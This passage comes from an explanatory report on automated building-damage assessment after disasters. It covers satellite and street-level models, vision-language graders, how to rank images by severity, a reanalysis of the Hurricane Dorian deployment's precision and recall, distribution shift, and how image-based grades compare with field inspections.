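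Satellite systems often compare images from before and after the disaster. *On the Deployment of Post-Disaster Building Damage Assessment Tools using Satellite Imagery*, by Gholami, Robinson and colleagues, describes a Siamese U-Net, a typical design from this period. The model passes both images through the same network, subtracts one result from the other and grades the difference. The team built it with the Netherlands Red Cross and prioritized speed over accuracy. It ran more than 50 times as fast as the winner of the 2019 xView2 competition, which combined four models and needed 24 passes for each input. Its damage F1 score was about 0.6, and it performed worst on the minor and major damage grades.

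### Results from 2025 and 2026

On xBD, the public satellite dataset, accuracy has improved little since the xView2 competition. Guo and colleagues tested nine models on 53,850 buildings, giving each model the same building footprints. Macro F1 ranged from 0.786 to 0.822, with the competition's winner scoring highest. The test images came from the same disasters as the training data. On a dataset from the Turkey earthquake, a baseline trained on xBD had an F1 of zero for minor damage, according to *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026).

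A macro F1 of 0.8 also doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. Damaged buildings tend to be close together, so a model can score well by judging the surrounding area rather than the building itself. Guo and colleagues tested for this using damaged buildings where fewer than a quarter of the neighbours were damaged. The nine models missed between 32% and 50% of them.

They then moved buildings in images of non-flood disasters into other neighbourhoods without changing the buildings' pixels. The seven models that could be tested this way labelled 73–87% of intact buildings as damaged when heavily damaged buildings surrounded them. When the researchers erased the building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models still labelled 56–89% of the empty plots as damaged. This is strong evidence that the surroundings drive many of the grades. The effect matters most where damage is scattered.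 In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, 43% of damaged buildings stood in mostly intact surroundings, compared with 10% in xBD's non-flood disasters.

To reduce the number of intact buildings classified as damaged because of damage nearby, the researchers added two small classifiers to an existing model and multiplied the three sets of scores. One classifier receives only the building and a narrow rim around it. The other also receives the surroundings, but during training the researchers often replaced these with another building's surroundings to make them a less reliable clue. The combination reduced these errors by 40–69%, with no loss of macro F1. For floods, the researchers left the original model unchanged because the surroundings are part of the definition of damage.

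Foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, have had mixed results. Xiao and colleagues built their five-class grader on one such model, DINOv3, and gave it only images taken after the disaster. Its macro F1 was 0.619 on 12,522 test buildings. It scored an F1 of 0.91 for undamaged buildings and 0.84 for total collapse, but did much worse on total roof damage, partly because only 145 test buildings had it. The training and test areas came from the same disasters, two hurricanes and the Los Angeles fires, so the result is weak evidence of how the grader would perform in a new one. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on xBD, the same design had the lowest macro F1 of the nine models but the best balance of results on buildings that differed from their neighbours.

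Written descriptions of damage can help a satellite model recognise the different forms that one grade takes. In *Beyond Static Semantics*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) give their model several descriptions of each grade and match them to each building. On xBD, it scored an average precision of 39.0 out of 100 for undamaged buildings, 21.7 for minor damage, 35.7 for major damage and 37.3 for destroyed buildings. These scores are not comparable with F1 because they also depend on the model finding each building's outline. The descriptions helped with minor damage, for which the best earlier method scored 19.1, but it was still the weakest grade by a wide margin.

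Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models on social media photographs and the accompanying posts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, was 73.6% accurate without extra training. Answering "severe" every time would have been slightly more accurate, because 96 of the 129 test examples showed severe damage. The model misclassified 17 of the 22 mild examples as severe. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples with human-checked explanations raised accuracy to 78.3% and macro F1 from 0.44 to 0.57. The F1 for mild damage rose from 0.15 to 0.49.

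They also calculated a penalty that treats underestimates as worse than overestimates. In one version, each level of underestimation adds 5 points and each level of overestimation adds 2, so grading a severe image as undamaged adds 10. Fine-tuning lowered the average penalty from 1.11 to 0.96 per image. By their counts, the improvement came entirely from overestimates, which fell from 24 to 16, while underestimates rose from 10 to 12. With only 129 examples, that rise could be chance, but there is no sign that fine-tuning reduced underestimates.

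In *Decoding the Disaster*, larger models reached similar accuracy on street-level photographs without training examples. Yin and colleagues compared three models' grades with reference grades from a fourth, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

| Model | Same overall grade | Graded too high | Graded too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 10.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.1% | 22.3% | 6.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.8% | 62.0% | 4.1% |

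GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Qwen had nearly the same agreement with the reference grades, but GPT-4o more often missed damage and Qwen more often exaggerated it. The reference grades, which came from Gemini, are a weak point. Two experts checked a fifth of them and agreed with 91.5% and 94.9% of the overall grades, but they were reviewing Gemini's answers and explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had graded the photographs from scratch.

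Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of recent general-purpose models in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*. They asked 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whether images showed buildings damaged by a disaster, which is a simpler question than how severe the damage is. Most ran at low reasoning settings. On average, the models detected damage in 68.5% of damaged scenes and reported it in 7.4% of intact ones. At those rates, if one scene in ten were damaged, precision would be about 51%. The selection rule for damaged scenes favoured those with many damaged buildings, so scattered damage would probably be harder to detect.

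Responders would naturally include a location in a request, but adding the name of the place changed the answers even though the image and question stayed the same. When the prompt named the site of a well-known disaster shown in the image, false alarms rose to 12.6% and detection to 72.7%. When it instead named a place with no such history, false alarms fell to 2.5% and detection to 54.5%. Adding the date of the disaster to the correct place name raised false alarms to 21.6%. An instruction to rely only on the image removed most of the date's effect, but it also cut detection of real damage by 21 percentage points.

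### Turning grades into a ranked list

A busy day can produce more images graded "severe" than a team can look at, so the team needs a way to rank them. It can use the probabilities the classifier assigns to each grade. A common choice is to rank images by expected severity, which is calculated by giving the grades the values 0, 1 and 2, multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results.

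| Photograph | None | Mild | Severe | Top grade | Expected severity (0, 1, 2) | Expected severity (0, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | Severe | 1.88 | 4.58 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | Severe | 1.25 | 2.90 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Mild | 1.30 | 2.35 |

A and B have the same top grade, but A ranks well above B because the classifier gave B a 30% share for no damage. With the values 0, 1 and 2, C also ranks above B despite its lower grade. If the team decides that severe damage should count five times as much as mild damage, B moves ahead of C, even though the classifier's output is the same. Emergency managers need to decide how much more severe damage should count, because that can't be determined from the training data.

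Expected severity also uses the order of the damage levels, which the pixel count ignores. In the earlier example of the partly collapsed house, the pixel shares give an expected severity of 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 3 with the footprint in place, and 1.17 with it one metre off. That one-metre shift lowers the house's grade by two levels but would hardly change its position in a ranked list.

The method works only if the shares roughly match how likely each grade is. Networks are often overconfident, and a team can check for this by testing whether about 90% of labelled images with a 90% share for "severe" are severe. The confidence given in a vision-language model's written answer may be less useful. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the median stated confidence was 85 out of 100 for false alarms caused by the place name and date and 90 for correct detections, so a list sorted by stated confidence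 would mix the two.

Asking such a model to set priorities directly carries the same risk as asking it for a grade. Chen and colleagues gave the 27 models one simulated rescue team and two sites, one damaged and one intact. The models sent the team to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the name of a known disaster location than when it had that of an unremarkable place. The simulation included no human analyst.

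### Severity and urgency

A less damaged building may need help before a more damaged one. On the Joint Damage Scale, a collapsed garden shed with nobody in it gets the highest grade, while a hospital with visible cracks and 200 patients inside gets "minor damage". An engineer should still see the hospital before anyone visits the shed. Urgency depends on who is inside, what the building is for, whether the damage is getting worse and whether help has already arrived, most of which the image doesn't show.

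Different damage grades can also call for different kinds of response. Xiao and colleagues link each of their classes to a decision: temporary weatherproofing for partial roof damage, an engineering inspection for partial structural damage, and the highest-priority safety response for total collapse. If the owner of a partly damaged house is still living there, grading the damage too low can leave them in an unsafe building.

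A system could add a building's function to its severity grade, but that information is often missing. In *DisasterInsight*, Tehrani, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to use OpenStreetMap to label the buildings in xBD by function, such as home, school or medical facility. They matched about half of the buildings to a map entry, but only 12–15% had an entry that gave a usable function. The vision-language models they tested were better at recognising visible damage than at identifying a building's function, and remained so after fine-tuning. A county's list of hospitals, schools and shelters is likely to be a better source, and staff can prepare it before the storm.

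## How often the system agreed with experts at Hurricane Dorian

Between 8 p.m. on 6 September 2019 and 2 p.m. on 8 September, while the disaster was still in progress, 28 trained volunteers examined 29,136 Dorian images that the system had already graded for damage. Imran and colleagues call these volunteers domain experts. They could not judge 1,086 of the images, which left 28,050. The experts saw only photographs, not the buildings themselves, so the results measure agreement about what a picture shows.

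### The two confusion matrices

The experts first decided whether an image showed any damage.

| Experts' answer | System: damage | System: no damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 2,088 | 712 | 2,800 |
| No damage | 5,954 | 19,296 | 25,250 |
| Total | 8,042 | 20,008 | 28,050 |

If they saw damage, they also graded it.

| Experts' answer | System: severe | System: mild | System: none | Total |
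|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 710 | 384 | 357 | 1,451 |
| Mild | 113 | 881 | 355 | 1,349 |
| None | 721 | 5,233 | 19,296 | 25,250 |
| Total | 1,544 | 6,498 | 20,008 | 28,050 |

The system and the experts agreed on 21,384 images in the first table (76%) and 20,887 in the second (74%). Imran and colleagues report these accuracies along with a precision of 0.89 for both tasks. The experts saw damage in only 2,088 of the 8,042 images the system flagged (26%), so the reported precision does not mean that about nine in ten flagged images showed damage.

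The 0.89 is an average over the classes, weighted by their size. Precision for "no damage" is 19,296 / 20,008, or 96%, and 90% of the images belong to that class:

0.10 × 0.26 + 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.89

The published recall figures, 0.76 and 0.74, have the same problem. Weighted recall always equals accuracy, because weighting each class's recall by its share of the images and adding the results gives the share of images classified correctly. Weighted F1, which Imran and colleagues give as 0.80 for both tasks, is only slightly more informative. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) questions why anyone would prefer it to accuracy, since it is harder to interpret.

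The rates for each class are more useful. Those below are calculations from the counts above, not figures that Imran and colleagues published.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage | 26% | 75% | 0.39 |
| Severe damage | 46% | 49% | 0.47 |
| Mild damage | 14% | 65% | 0.22 |
| No damage | 96% | 76% | 0.85 |

The system's macro F1 on the Dorian images was 0.62 for detecting damage and 0.52 for grading its severity, compared with 0.737 for grading held-out images from earlier disasters. When the system and the experts both classified an image as showing damage, they gave it the same grade 76% of the time. When their grades differed, the system usually underestimated the damage. It graded 384 severe images as mild and 113 mild images as severe.

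### Accuracy when most images show no damage

A system that always answered "no damage" would have agreed with the experts on 25,250 of the 28,050 images, or 90%. That is 14 percentage points higher than the real system, but it would have found no damaged houses. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, is a fairer comparison. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) shows that a rule that never flags anything scores 50% on this measure. The Dorian system scores about 75%, so it was clearly better than a constant answer.

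Precision was low largely because few of the images showed damage. The system wrongly flagged 24% of the undamaged images, which outnumbered the damaged ones nine to one. In its training collection, 59% of the images showed damage. With that share of damaged images and the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would be 82%.

A model that often mistakes undamaged scenes for damaged ones can still score well on a test set made up mostly of damage. Zhang and colleagues tested a small vision-language model on 129 images, only 11 of which showed little or no damage. The fine-tuned model graded seven of those 11 as damaged, but these errors lowered its accuracy by only about five percentage points. Eleven images are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but on a stream like Dorian's that rate would largely determine how many useless images people had to review.

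### The grades as a way to rank images

Most flagged images showed no damage, but the experts saw damage much more often in images the system graded as more severe. They saw it in 53% of the images graded severe, 19% of those graded mild and 3.6% of those graded none. They saw severe damage in 46%, 6% and 1.8% of these groups, respectively.

Suppose a team works through the 28,050 images in order of grade, starting with severe.

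| Images reviewed so far | Share of all images | Damaged images found | Severely damaged images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded severe | 5.5% | 823 (29%) | 710 (49%) |
| Graded severe or mild | 28.7% | 2,088 (75%) | 1,094 (75%) |
| All | 100% | 2,800 | 1,451 |

If the images were in random order, the first 1,544 would contain about 154 damaged ones instead of 823. To find the remaining quarter of the damage, the team would have to look at about 28 images graded "none" for each damaged one.

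These rates also suggest that the images graded severe are a reasonable place for a person to start looking. The mild grade is too unreliable to map without checking, since four in five of the images given it showed no damage. Damage was unlikely in images graded none, but half of the damaged images in that group showed severe damage.

### Which images the experts saw

Every couple of hours, the researchers drew a batch of images from a recent time window of varying length for the experts to review. According to their 2020 paper, most batches contained all the images graded severe or mild and some of those graded none. The reviewed images were therefore not a simple random sample of the stream. In their 2022 paper, Imran and colleagues explain that feedback on damage images was more valuable for understanding the model's weaknesses.

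Choosing which items to check based on the machine's answer is a known problem in medicine. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, describe how doctors tend to send patients who test positive for a definitive examination more often than those who test negative. Doctors therefore find few of the cases the test missed, so its recall looks better than it is.

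At Dorian the bias probably ran in the opposite direction, because the published counts don't match the description of the sampling. The experts judged 42% of the images the system graded mild and 39% of those it graded none, but only 14% of those it graded severe. The 1,086 images they could not judge don't account for this gap, since the experts would have seen only 24% of the severe group even if the system had graded all of those images severe. The papers do not explain the difference.

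The images the experts examined also came from a longer period than the review dates suggest. Only 16,317 images reached the damage classifier from 6 to 8 September, so at least 12,800 of the examined images must have arrived earlier.

### Recall across the whole stream

The Begg and Greenes method, a standard correction for selective checking, works if the unchecked items resemble the checked ones that got the same machine result. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes how it works for a breast cancer test. The method calculates the share of checked patients who had the disease, separately for positive and negative results, and applies that share to the unchecked patients with the same result. An equivalent correction for Dorian would multiply the damage rate the experts found in each grade by the number of images the system gave that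 grade.

| System's grade | Images in the stream | Share judged by experts | Damage rate among those judged | Estimated damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 11,044 | 14% | 53.3% | 5,890 |
| Mild | 15,342 | 42% | 19.5% | 2,990 |
| None | 51,194 | 39% | 3.6% | 1,820 |
| Total | 77,580 | 36% | 10.0% | 10,700 |

The system flagged 8,880 of the estimated 10,700 damaged images, a recall of 83%. The correction changes the other figures too:

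| Measure | Images judged by experts | Estimate for the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of damage | 10% | 14% |
| Precision, any damage | 26% | 34% |
| Recall, any damage | 75% | 83% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 75% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no damage" | 90% | 86% |

The damage rates within each grade don't depend on how many images of that grade the experts saw, so they are the safest figures to use from this deployment.

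The recall estimate of 83% assumes that, within each grade, the unjudged images show damage as often as the judged ones. This may not hold, because the review ended on 8 September and the experts never saw the 2,235 images graded "severe" that arrived after that date, a fifth of all images with that grade. Recall would be 75% if the unjudged images graded "none" showed damage twice as often as the judged ones, and 88% if they showed it half as often. It would be 78% if instead the unjudged images graded "severe" showed damage half as often as the judged ones.

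Allowing for damaged images that the junk filter discarded, at the rate seen in its 2017 test, lowers the 83% to roughly 80%.

Because the sample is large, the standard formula gives the 26% precision a margin of error of only plus or minus one percentage point. But the formula assumes that the images are independent, and many of them showed the same storm track or the same wrecked neighbourhood. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates the problem with 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 people. If segments from the same person are strongly correlated, all 600 provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones. The true uncertainty at Dorian is therefore larger than one point, though how much larger can't be calculated from the published counts.

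### How far to trust the experts' answers

Only one expert judged each image. Imran and colleagues considered this enough because the reviewers were trained, and the team lead checked about 2,000 of the judgments afterwards. The published feedback from that check lists the system's weaknesses but gives no error rate for the reviewers.

*Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) divides the errors people make when labeling crisis posts into mistakes, such as misunderstanding a category, and slips, such as clicking the wrong button. Even rare slips could affect the recall figure, because undamaged images were so common. If experts wrongly clicked "damage" on 1% of the undamaged images the system had graded "none", about 195 of the 712 apparent misses would be the experts' errors, and recall on the judged images would be 80% instead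 of 75%.

The review page also highlighted the system's answer, which may have made the experts more likely to agree with it. Accepting false alarms would make precision look too high, and accepting a grade of "none" for damaged houses would make recall look too high. The experts rejected 74% of the damage grades, so they did not simply accept every answer. They rejected only 3.6% of the "none" grades, which could mean that those grades were mostly right, that the experts missed some damage, or both.

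Having a second expert judge some of the images would have helped to measure individual experts' errors, but only if the second expert could not see the system's answers. In the more recent test by Yin and colleagues, two experts gave the same overall severity for 95.4% of the photographs they both checked, but both could see the same model's answers.

### The damage the system missed

Imran and colleagues examined the disagreements by type and considered missed damage the most important error, because a single picture may be the only information from an area. The system found no damage in 25% of the images that experts graded severe and 26% of those they graded mild. These similar rates suggest that the kind of scene mattered more than how faint the damage was, since severe damage should otherwise have been much easier to detect.

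Most of the 357 missed images of severe damage showed flooding. Others were dark or foggy, or were aerial photographs of a wide area. Collages also caused errors, especially when only some of their pictures showed damage. In many of the 355 missed images of mild damage, something blocked part of the view, such as people or, in one image, a white door that hid about 80% of the scene. The system also missed pictures of trees in strong wind, which the experts had counted as mild damage.

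### The scenes it mistook for damage

The system graded 5,233 of its 5,954 false alarms as mild. Most of these showed maps of the hurricane's path, which a person can dismiss at a glance. The rest included rough seas, memes with flood scenes, and groups of people.

Most of the 721 images that the system wrongly graded severe looked like damage. Many contained wood lying in irregular patterns. Examples include a pile of rubbish that resembled building debris, a wooden walkway with uneven planks, and a dog sitting on bark or small pieces of wood.

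### Which errors more training data could fix

Errors on storm maps should be the easiest to fix. The classifier's training images included few suitable examples of maps and memes. Imran and colleagues expect that adding them as hard negatives, which are training images that resemble the target but are labelled "no damage", would solve most of the problem. Removing half of the false alarms graded mild would raise precision on the judged images from 26% to 38%, even if the classifier got no better at recognising damage. A separate map detector placed before the classifier could have the same effect.

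Experiments on a larger collection support the use of hard negatives. In *Incidents1M*, Weber, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise 43 kinds of incident, such as fires and vehicle accidents. They scored it by mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right images above the others. Trained only on the 977,088 images that showed an incident, the model scored 62.8 out of 100. Adding about 810,000 images that people had marked as not showing a given incident, such as one of an intact aeroplane, raised the score to 67.2. A model trained on a random quarter of the combined set, about 447,000 images, scored 64.0. It did better than the first model with fewer than half as many images, which suggests that the choice of examples matters as well as their number.

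More training data should also reduce missed floods, because the Dorian training images included too few floods. On Twitter pictures from real disasters, Weber and colleagues' model had an average precision of about 93% for two floods, compared with 78% for four earthquakes. Part of that gap exists because flood scenes made up a larger share of the flood collections than earthquake scenes did of the earthquake collections. Fine-tuning also removed nearly all the missed floods in Fuad and Qian's test, though the doubts about their test set apply here too. If more flood images had let the Dorian system catch half of the severe damage it missed, recall on the judged images would have risen from 75% to 81%.

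For dark and foggy scenes, Imran and colleagues recommend more training examples and software that adjusts brightness and contrast before the image reaches the classifier. Neither can recover detail that the camera did not capture. For wide aerial views, the researchers suggest separate models for aerial and ground pictures, each able to assess individual objects. Collages also need different handling, such as being split into separate pictures before grading.

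Images that closely resemble damage are the hardest to classify. Imran and colleagues doubt that more labelled data would always be enough to separate a rough sea from a flood, and they suggest also using the surroundings. Healthy crops near a suspicious object, for example, would make severe damage less likely. But relying on surroundings could also cause errors. Guo and colleagues later found that satellite models often misjudge a building when its condition differs from that of its neighbours.

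Newer models still have these difficulties. In the street-level test by Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o matched the reference grades in 78% of cases for flooding but only 53% for debris, while Qwen3.6-27B matched them in 76% for flooding and 66% for debris. Some of the remaining errors were in distinguishing levels of severity, which required evidence from outside the picture that more training photographs would not supply.

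## Accuracy in new disasters and against inspection on the ground

The Dorian classifier did worse on images of the storm than on held-out images from the earlier disasters it was trained on. Part of the drop came from the low base rate, and part from scenes that the training images barely covered, such as storm maps and floods. Both are forms of distribution shift, in which the images in use differ from those in training.

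### Why every disaster differs from the training data

A classifier learns which patterns of pixels went with which grade in its training images, and those associations may not hold in a new disaster. A fire leaves ash and bare walls, while a flood can ruin a house and leave its roof untouched. Roofs in the new area may be made of a different material, the houses may stand closer together, and the camera may be higher or at a different angle.

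According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, the disaster itself causes a shift by changing how buildings across the whole area look. It also changes how common damage is. In one dataset that labels buildings as washed away or surviving, almost 40% of the buildings are in the damaged group, compared with 10% of the images that experts judged for Dorian.

*HASTE* cites a study of 13 disasters in which models trained on past events lost accuracy on new ones. Engineers can't fully prepare for a new disaster in advance, because they don't know which sensor will supply the first usable images. Images from before the disaster may be years old or missing.

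Texas A&M's drone system, later named CLARKE, performed weakly in Pennsylvania, where the remnants of Hurricane Debby caused flooding in 2024. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* attributes this mainly to terrain, since the training images included no mountainous regions. But the Pennsylvania images also came from a crewed aircraft and were coarser than typical drone images.

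### Leaving whole disasters out of training

Manzini and colleagues kept four disasters out of training so that the test images would not share the lighting, cameras and building styles of the training images.

| | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters | Hurricanes Ian, Ida, Laura and Harvey, the Kilauea eruption, the Champlain Towers collapse | Hurricanes Michael and Idalia, the Musset Bayou fire, the Mayfield tornado |
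| Building labels | 17,624 | 4,092 |

The best model's macro F1 of 0.554 is an average over five classes, the four damage grades and "un-classified" for footprints with no obvious building. Two of the four test disasters involved a hazard missing from the training data, which included no wildfires or tornadoes. Random guessing would score 0.175, so the model learned something that carries over to new disasters, but its score is too low for anyone to rely on its grade for a particular house.

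An exercise in May 2026 also tested the system on unfamiliar images from Florida and Missouri. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* reports a micro F1 of 0.834 for buildings and describes the transfer to Missouri as good. Micro F1 pools all the classes before calculating the score and equals accuracy when every building gets exactly one label, so the system graded about 267 of the 320 buildings correctly. Only 31 buildings were damaged, so answering "no damage" every time would have been right for about 289. With so little damage, the exercise can reveal false alarms but can't show whether the system would recognise destroyed houses in Missouri.

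The road model did much worse. It labelled 35.3% of the road length as damaged when the true figure was about 5%, and the team concluded that the model was not ready for use in a disaster. Misaligned road lines, shadows, dark tar surfaces and overhanging trees caused errors.

### Resolution and misplaced footprints at Debby and Helene

In the 2024 hurricane deployments, the system graded 415 buildings in Florida. The images varied far more than those it had trained on.

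| Scene | Aircraft | Centimetres per pixel | Size of file received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branford, Florida (Debby) | Drone | 4.51 | 14.1 GB |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania (Debby) | Crewed | 9–11 | 456 GB |
| Mayo, Florida (Helene) | Drone | 1.65 | 7.01 GB |
| Dekle Beach, Florida (Helene) | Drone | 25.3 | 0.015 GB |

A house ten metres wide spans about 600 pixels in the Mayo images and 40 in the Dekle Beach file. The same type of drone photographed both places, but the Dekle Beach file had been shrunk, and Manzini and colleagues withheld the grades based on it. They received the full-size images only after the field crews had gone home. The sample was very small: of 46 buildings, 38 (82.6%) changed grade with the resolution and 18 (39.1%) with the footprints.

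These percentages set a minimum for the errors, though they are not error rates themselves. When two versions give a building different grades, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. At least one of the two Dekle Beach resolutions therefore produced wrong grades for 41% of the buildings or more. It is more likely to be the low-resolution version, since the model had trained on much sharper images.

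The loss of accuracy is a different quantity. It is the share of buildings whose grade went from right to wrong, minus the share whose grade went from wrong to right:

accuracy lost = P(right → wrong) − P(wrong → right) ≤ P(grade changed)

In their later paper on the deployment, Manzini and colleagues write that misalignment "degraded model performance by at least 39.1%". But misalignment could have lowered accuracy at Dekle Beach by at most 39.1 percentage points, and the true loss may have been much smaller. In their test on the four held-out disasters, where they had labels, using uncorrected footprints lowered macro F1 by only 0.03.

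A trained person can catch both kinds of failure, because a blurred scene and a footprint drawn beside its house are easy to see. The team needed 13 manual adjustments to correct the 46 footprints at Dekle Beach. In one group of seven buildings in Pennsylvania, misplaced footprints had changed the grades of six.

### What counts as ground truth

Inspectors' official damage grades are the ideal ground truth, but they are hard to obtain. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) explain that agencies often can't share them because of privacy rules and other restrictions. They identified 11 datasets for training aerial damage classifiers, all labeled by people looking at images.

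*Learning from Multimodal and Multitemporal Earth Observation Data for Building Damage Mapping* (2020) took its damage labels from ground surveys for two earthquakes and a tsunami, but from visual readings of images for four other earthquakes.

California's fire agency, CAL FIRE, sends inspectors to grade individual structures by the percentage damaged, and counts any structure over 50% damaged as destroyed. *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss* (2026) retrieved 12,137 of these inspection records for the 2025 Palisades Fire, only 56 of them for structures that inspectors could not reach. The inspectors also recorded details such as vent screens, siding and windows.

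The term "ground truth" is often used loosely. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) evaluates its method on the Palisades Fire and the nearby Eaton Fire. Its "ground-truth labels" started as Microsoft's damage maps, which experts then reviewed and corrected. A high score against such labels means that a model's output matches a corrected map, which may differ from what inspectors found.

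Comparing a map with inspections is also difficult because the two use different scales. *xBD* (2019), the paper that introduced the main satellite dataset, explains that the HAZUS hurricane criteria depend partly on the condition of windows and walls, which analysts can't easily judge from a satellite image. The dataset therefore uses a separate scale for images, the Joint Damage Scale. Manzini and colleagues point out that nobody has defined how its grades correspond to those inspectors use. Manzini and Gottron, in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, describe ongoing work to compare drone data from Hurricane Ian with FEMA's assessments on the ground.

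### Drone and satellite labels for the same buildings

Without inspections, researchers can still check whether people give a building the same grade from two kinds of image. Manzini and colleagues did this for 15,814 buildings photographed by both drones and satellites after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey, about 90% of them after Ian.

The researchers designed the audit to rule out other explanations for any disagreement. Annotators used the same footprints and the same damage scale for both sources. The satellite images were taken between five days before and two days after the drone images, and the researchers excluded a scene in which the floodwater had changed between the two. The people who labelled and reviewed the satellite images never saw the drone images or their labels.

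Most buildings appeared in more than one satellite image, so the disagreement rate depends on which image the researchers chose.

| Satellite image chosen for each building | Share of labels that differ from the drone label |
|---|---|
| One whose label matches the drone label, if there is one | 29% |
| The one closest in time to the drone image | 32% |
| The one closest in time to the disaster | 33% |
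| One whose label differs from the drone label, if there is one | 36% |

The 29.02% figure is therefore a lower bound. Random inconsistency between satellite labels can't explain it, because labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4% of the time.

When the two sources disagreed, the satellite label was usually the less severe one. Satellite images produced about 21% more "no damage" labels than drone images did, and far fewer labels of minor and major damage. Buildings labelled "minor damage" from drone images were more often labelled "no damage" than "minor damage" from satellite images. The two sources gave nearly the same number of "destroyed" labels. Satellite images may show that a house is gone but not that part of its roof is missing, which would explain this pattern.

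Drone images are sharper, so their labels are probably more accurate for roof damage, but the audit can't confirm this. Both labels may be wrong if storm surge has destroyed the inside of a house. The audit covered only hurricanes, and it didn't measure variation between drone images because each building had only one drone label.

People are also less consistent when they label coarser images. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, a committee checked labels that had already passed one reviewer. It changed 6.85% of labels on drone images, 14.05% on images from crewed aircraft and 20.86% on satellite images. Most of the original annotators were school students, so professional analysts' labels might need fewer corrections.

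A satellite model trained on drone labels would learn to predict damage that isn't visible in its own images. Manzini and colleagues question the value of a ten-point improvement on image-based labels when the labels change by 29% depending on the source. That is a little too pessimistic, because better agreement with satellite labels could still reduce obvious errors. But it wouldn't show that the map was any closer to what an inspector would find.

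Manzini and colleagues cite a 2024 National Academies study of Lake Charles, Louisiana, where agencies used drone images in place of ground inspections after Hurricane Laura in 2020. People mislabelled the damage, and repairable houses were demolished as a result. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters. In this case people overestimated the damage, whereas the satellite labels usually underestimate it, so treating every image-based grade as a minimum would not be safe either.

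### Image-based maps compared with field surveys

Few studies have compared damage maps with surveys on the ground, and their results vary widely.

| Disaster | Who or what graded the images | Result against the field survey |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | People, from satellite images | Kappa 0.22 |
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | People, from aerial images | Kappa 0.31 |
| Christchurch earthquake, 2011 | A network of volunteer scientists | 36% correct, 64% of damaged buildings missed |
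| Typhoon Haiyan, 2013 | Online volunteers | 36% correct |
| Rolling Fork tornado, 2023 | A model trained on that event | Precision 0.86, recall 0.80 |
| Turkey earthquakes, 2023, dialysis centres | Two models | None and one of four damaged centres found |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

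The Haiyan study is the most detailed test of human readers. OpenStreetMap volunteers graded building damage in the Philippines from satellite images, and trained local students then visited 1,340 buildings without knowing the volunteers' grades. The table shows the results from IMPACT Initiatives' *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014).

| Grade | Volunteers | Field survey |
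|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 32.8% | 14.0% |
| Major damage | 29.2% | 39.2% |
| No or partial damage | 38.1% | 46.8% |

If someone had assigned the volunteers' grades to buildings at random, they would have matched the survey for 34% of buildings:

0.328 × 0.140 + 0.292 × 0.392 + 0.381 × 0.468 = 0.34

The volunteers' 36% was therefore barely better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.03. Only 16% of the buildings they marked as destroyed had been destroyed, and half of those they marked as undamaged had major damage or worse.

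The survey also had weaknesses. It began 20 days after the typhoon, 10 to 13 days after the volunteers graded the images, so owners could have repaired some houses in between. The students had little background in construction and used a different scale from the volunteers. These problems could explain some of the mismatches but are unlikely to explain all of them.

The volunteers overestimated damage most in Tacloban, the city that received the most media attention. IMPACT Initiatives suggests that news coverage may have led them to expect destruction there. In Carles, which received little attention, they never overestimated damage, but got only 39% of buildings right.

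Models have done both better and worse than this. At Rolling Fork, Mississippi, researchers checked a model's results against 830 field assessments that they had matched to nearby buildings. *HASTE* reports a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.80, the best result in the table. Tornadoes are a favourable case because the torn-off roofs and scattered walls are visible to satellites.

Earthquake damage is harder to detect. In *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) tested maps that Microsoft and Google had made after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, using 38 hospitals and dialysis centres. They report that each map flagged three of the seven damaged facilities (42.9%), and that one map wrongly flagged 6% of the undamaged ones and the other 3%. Because only seven facilities were damaged, the confidence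 interval for recall is wide, from 10% to 82%.

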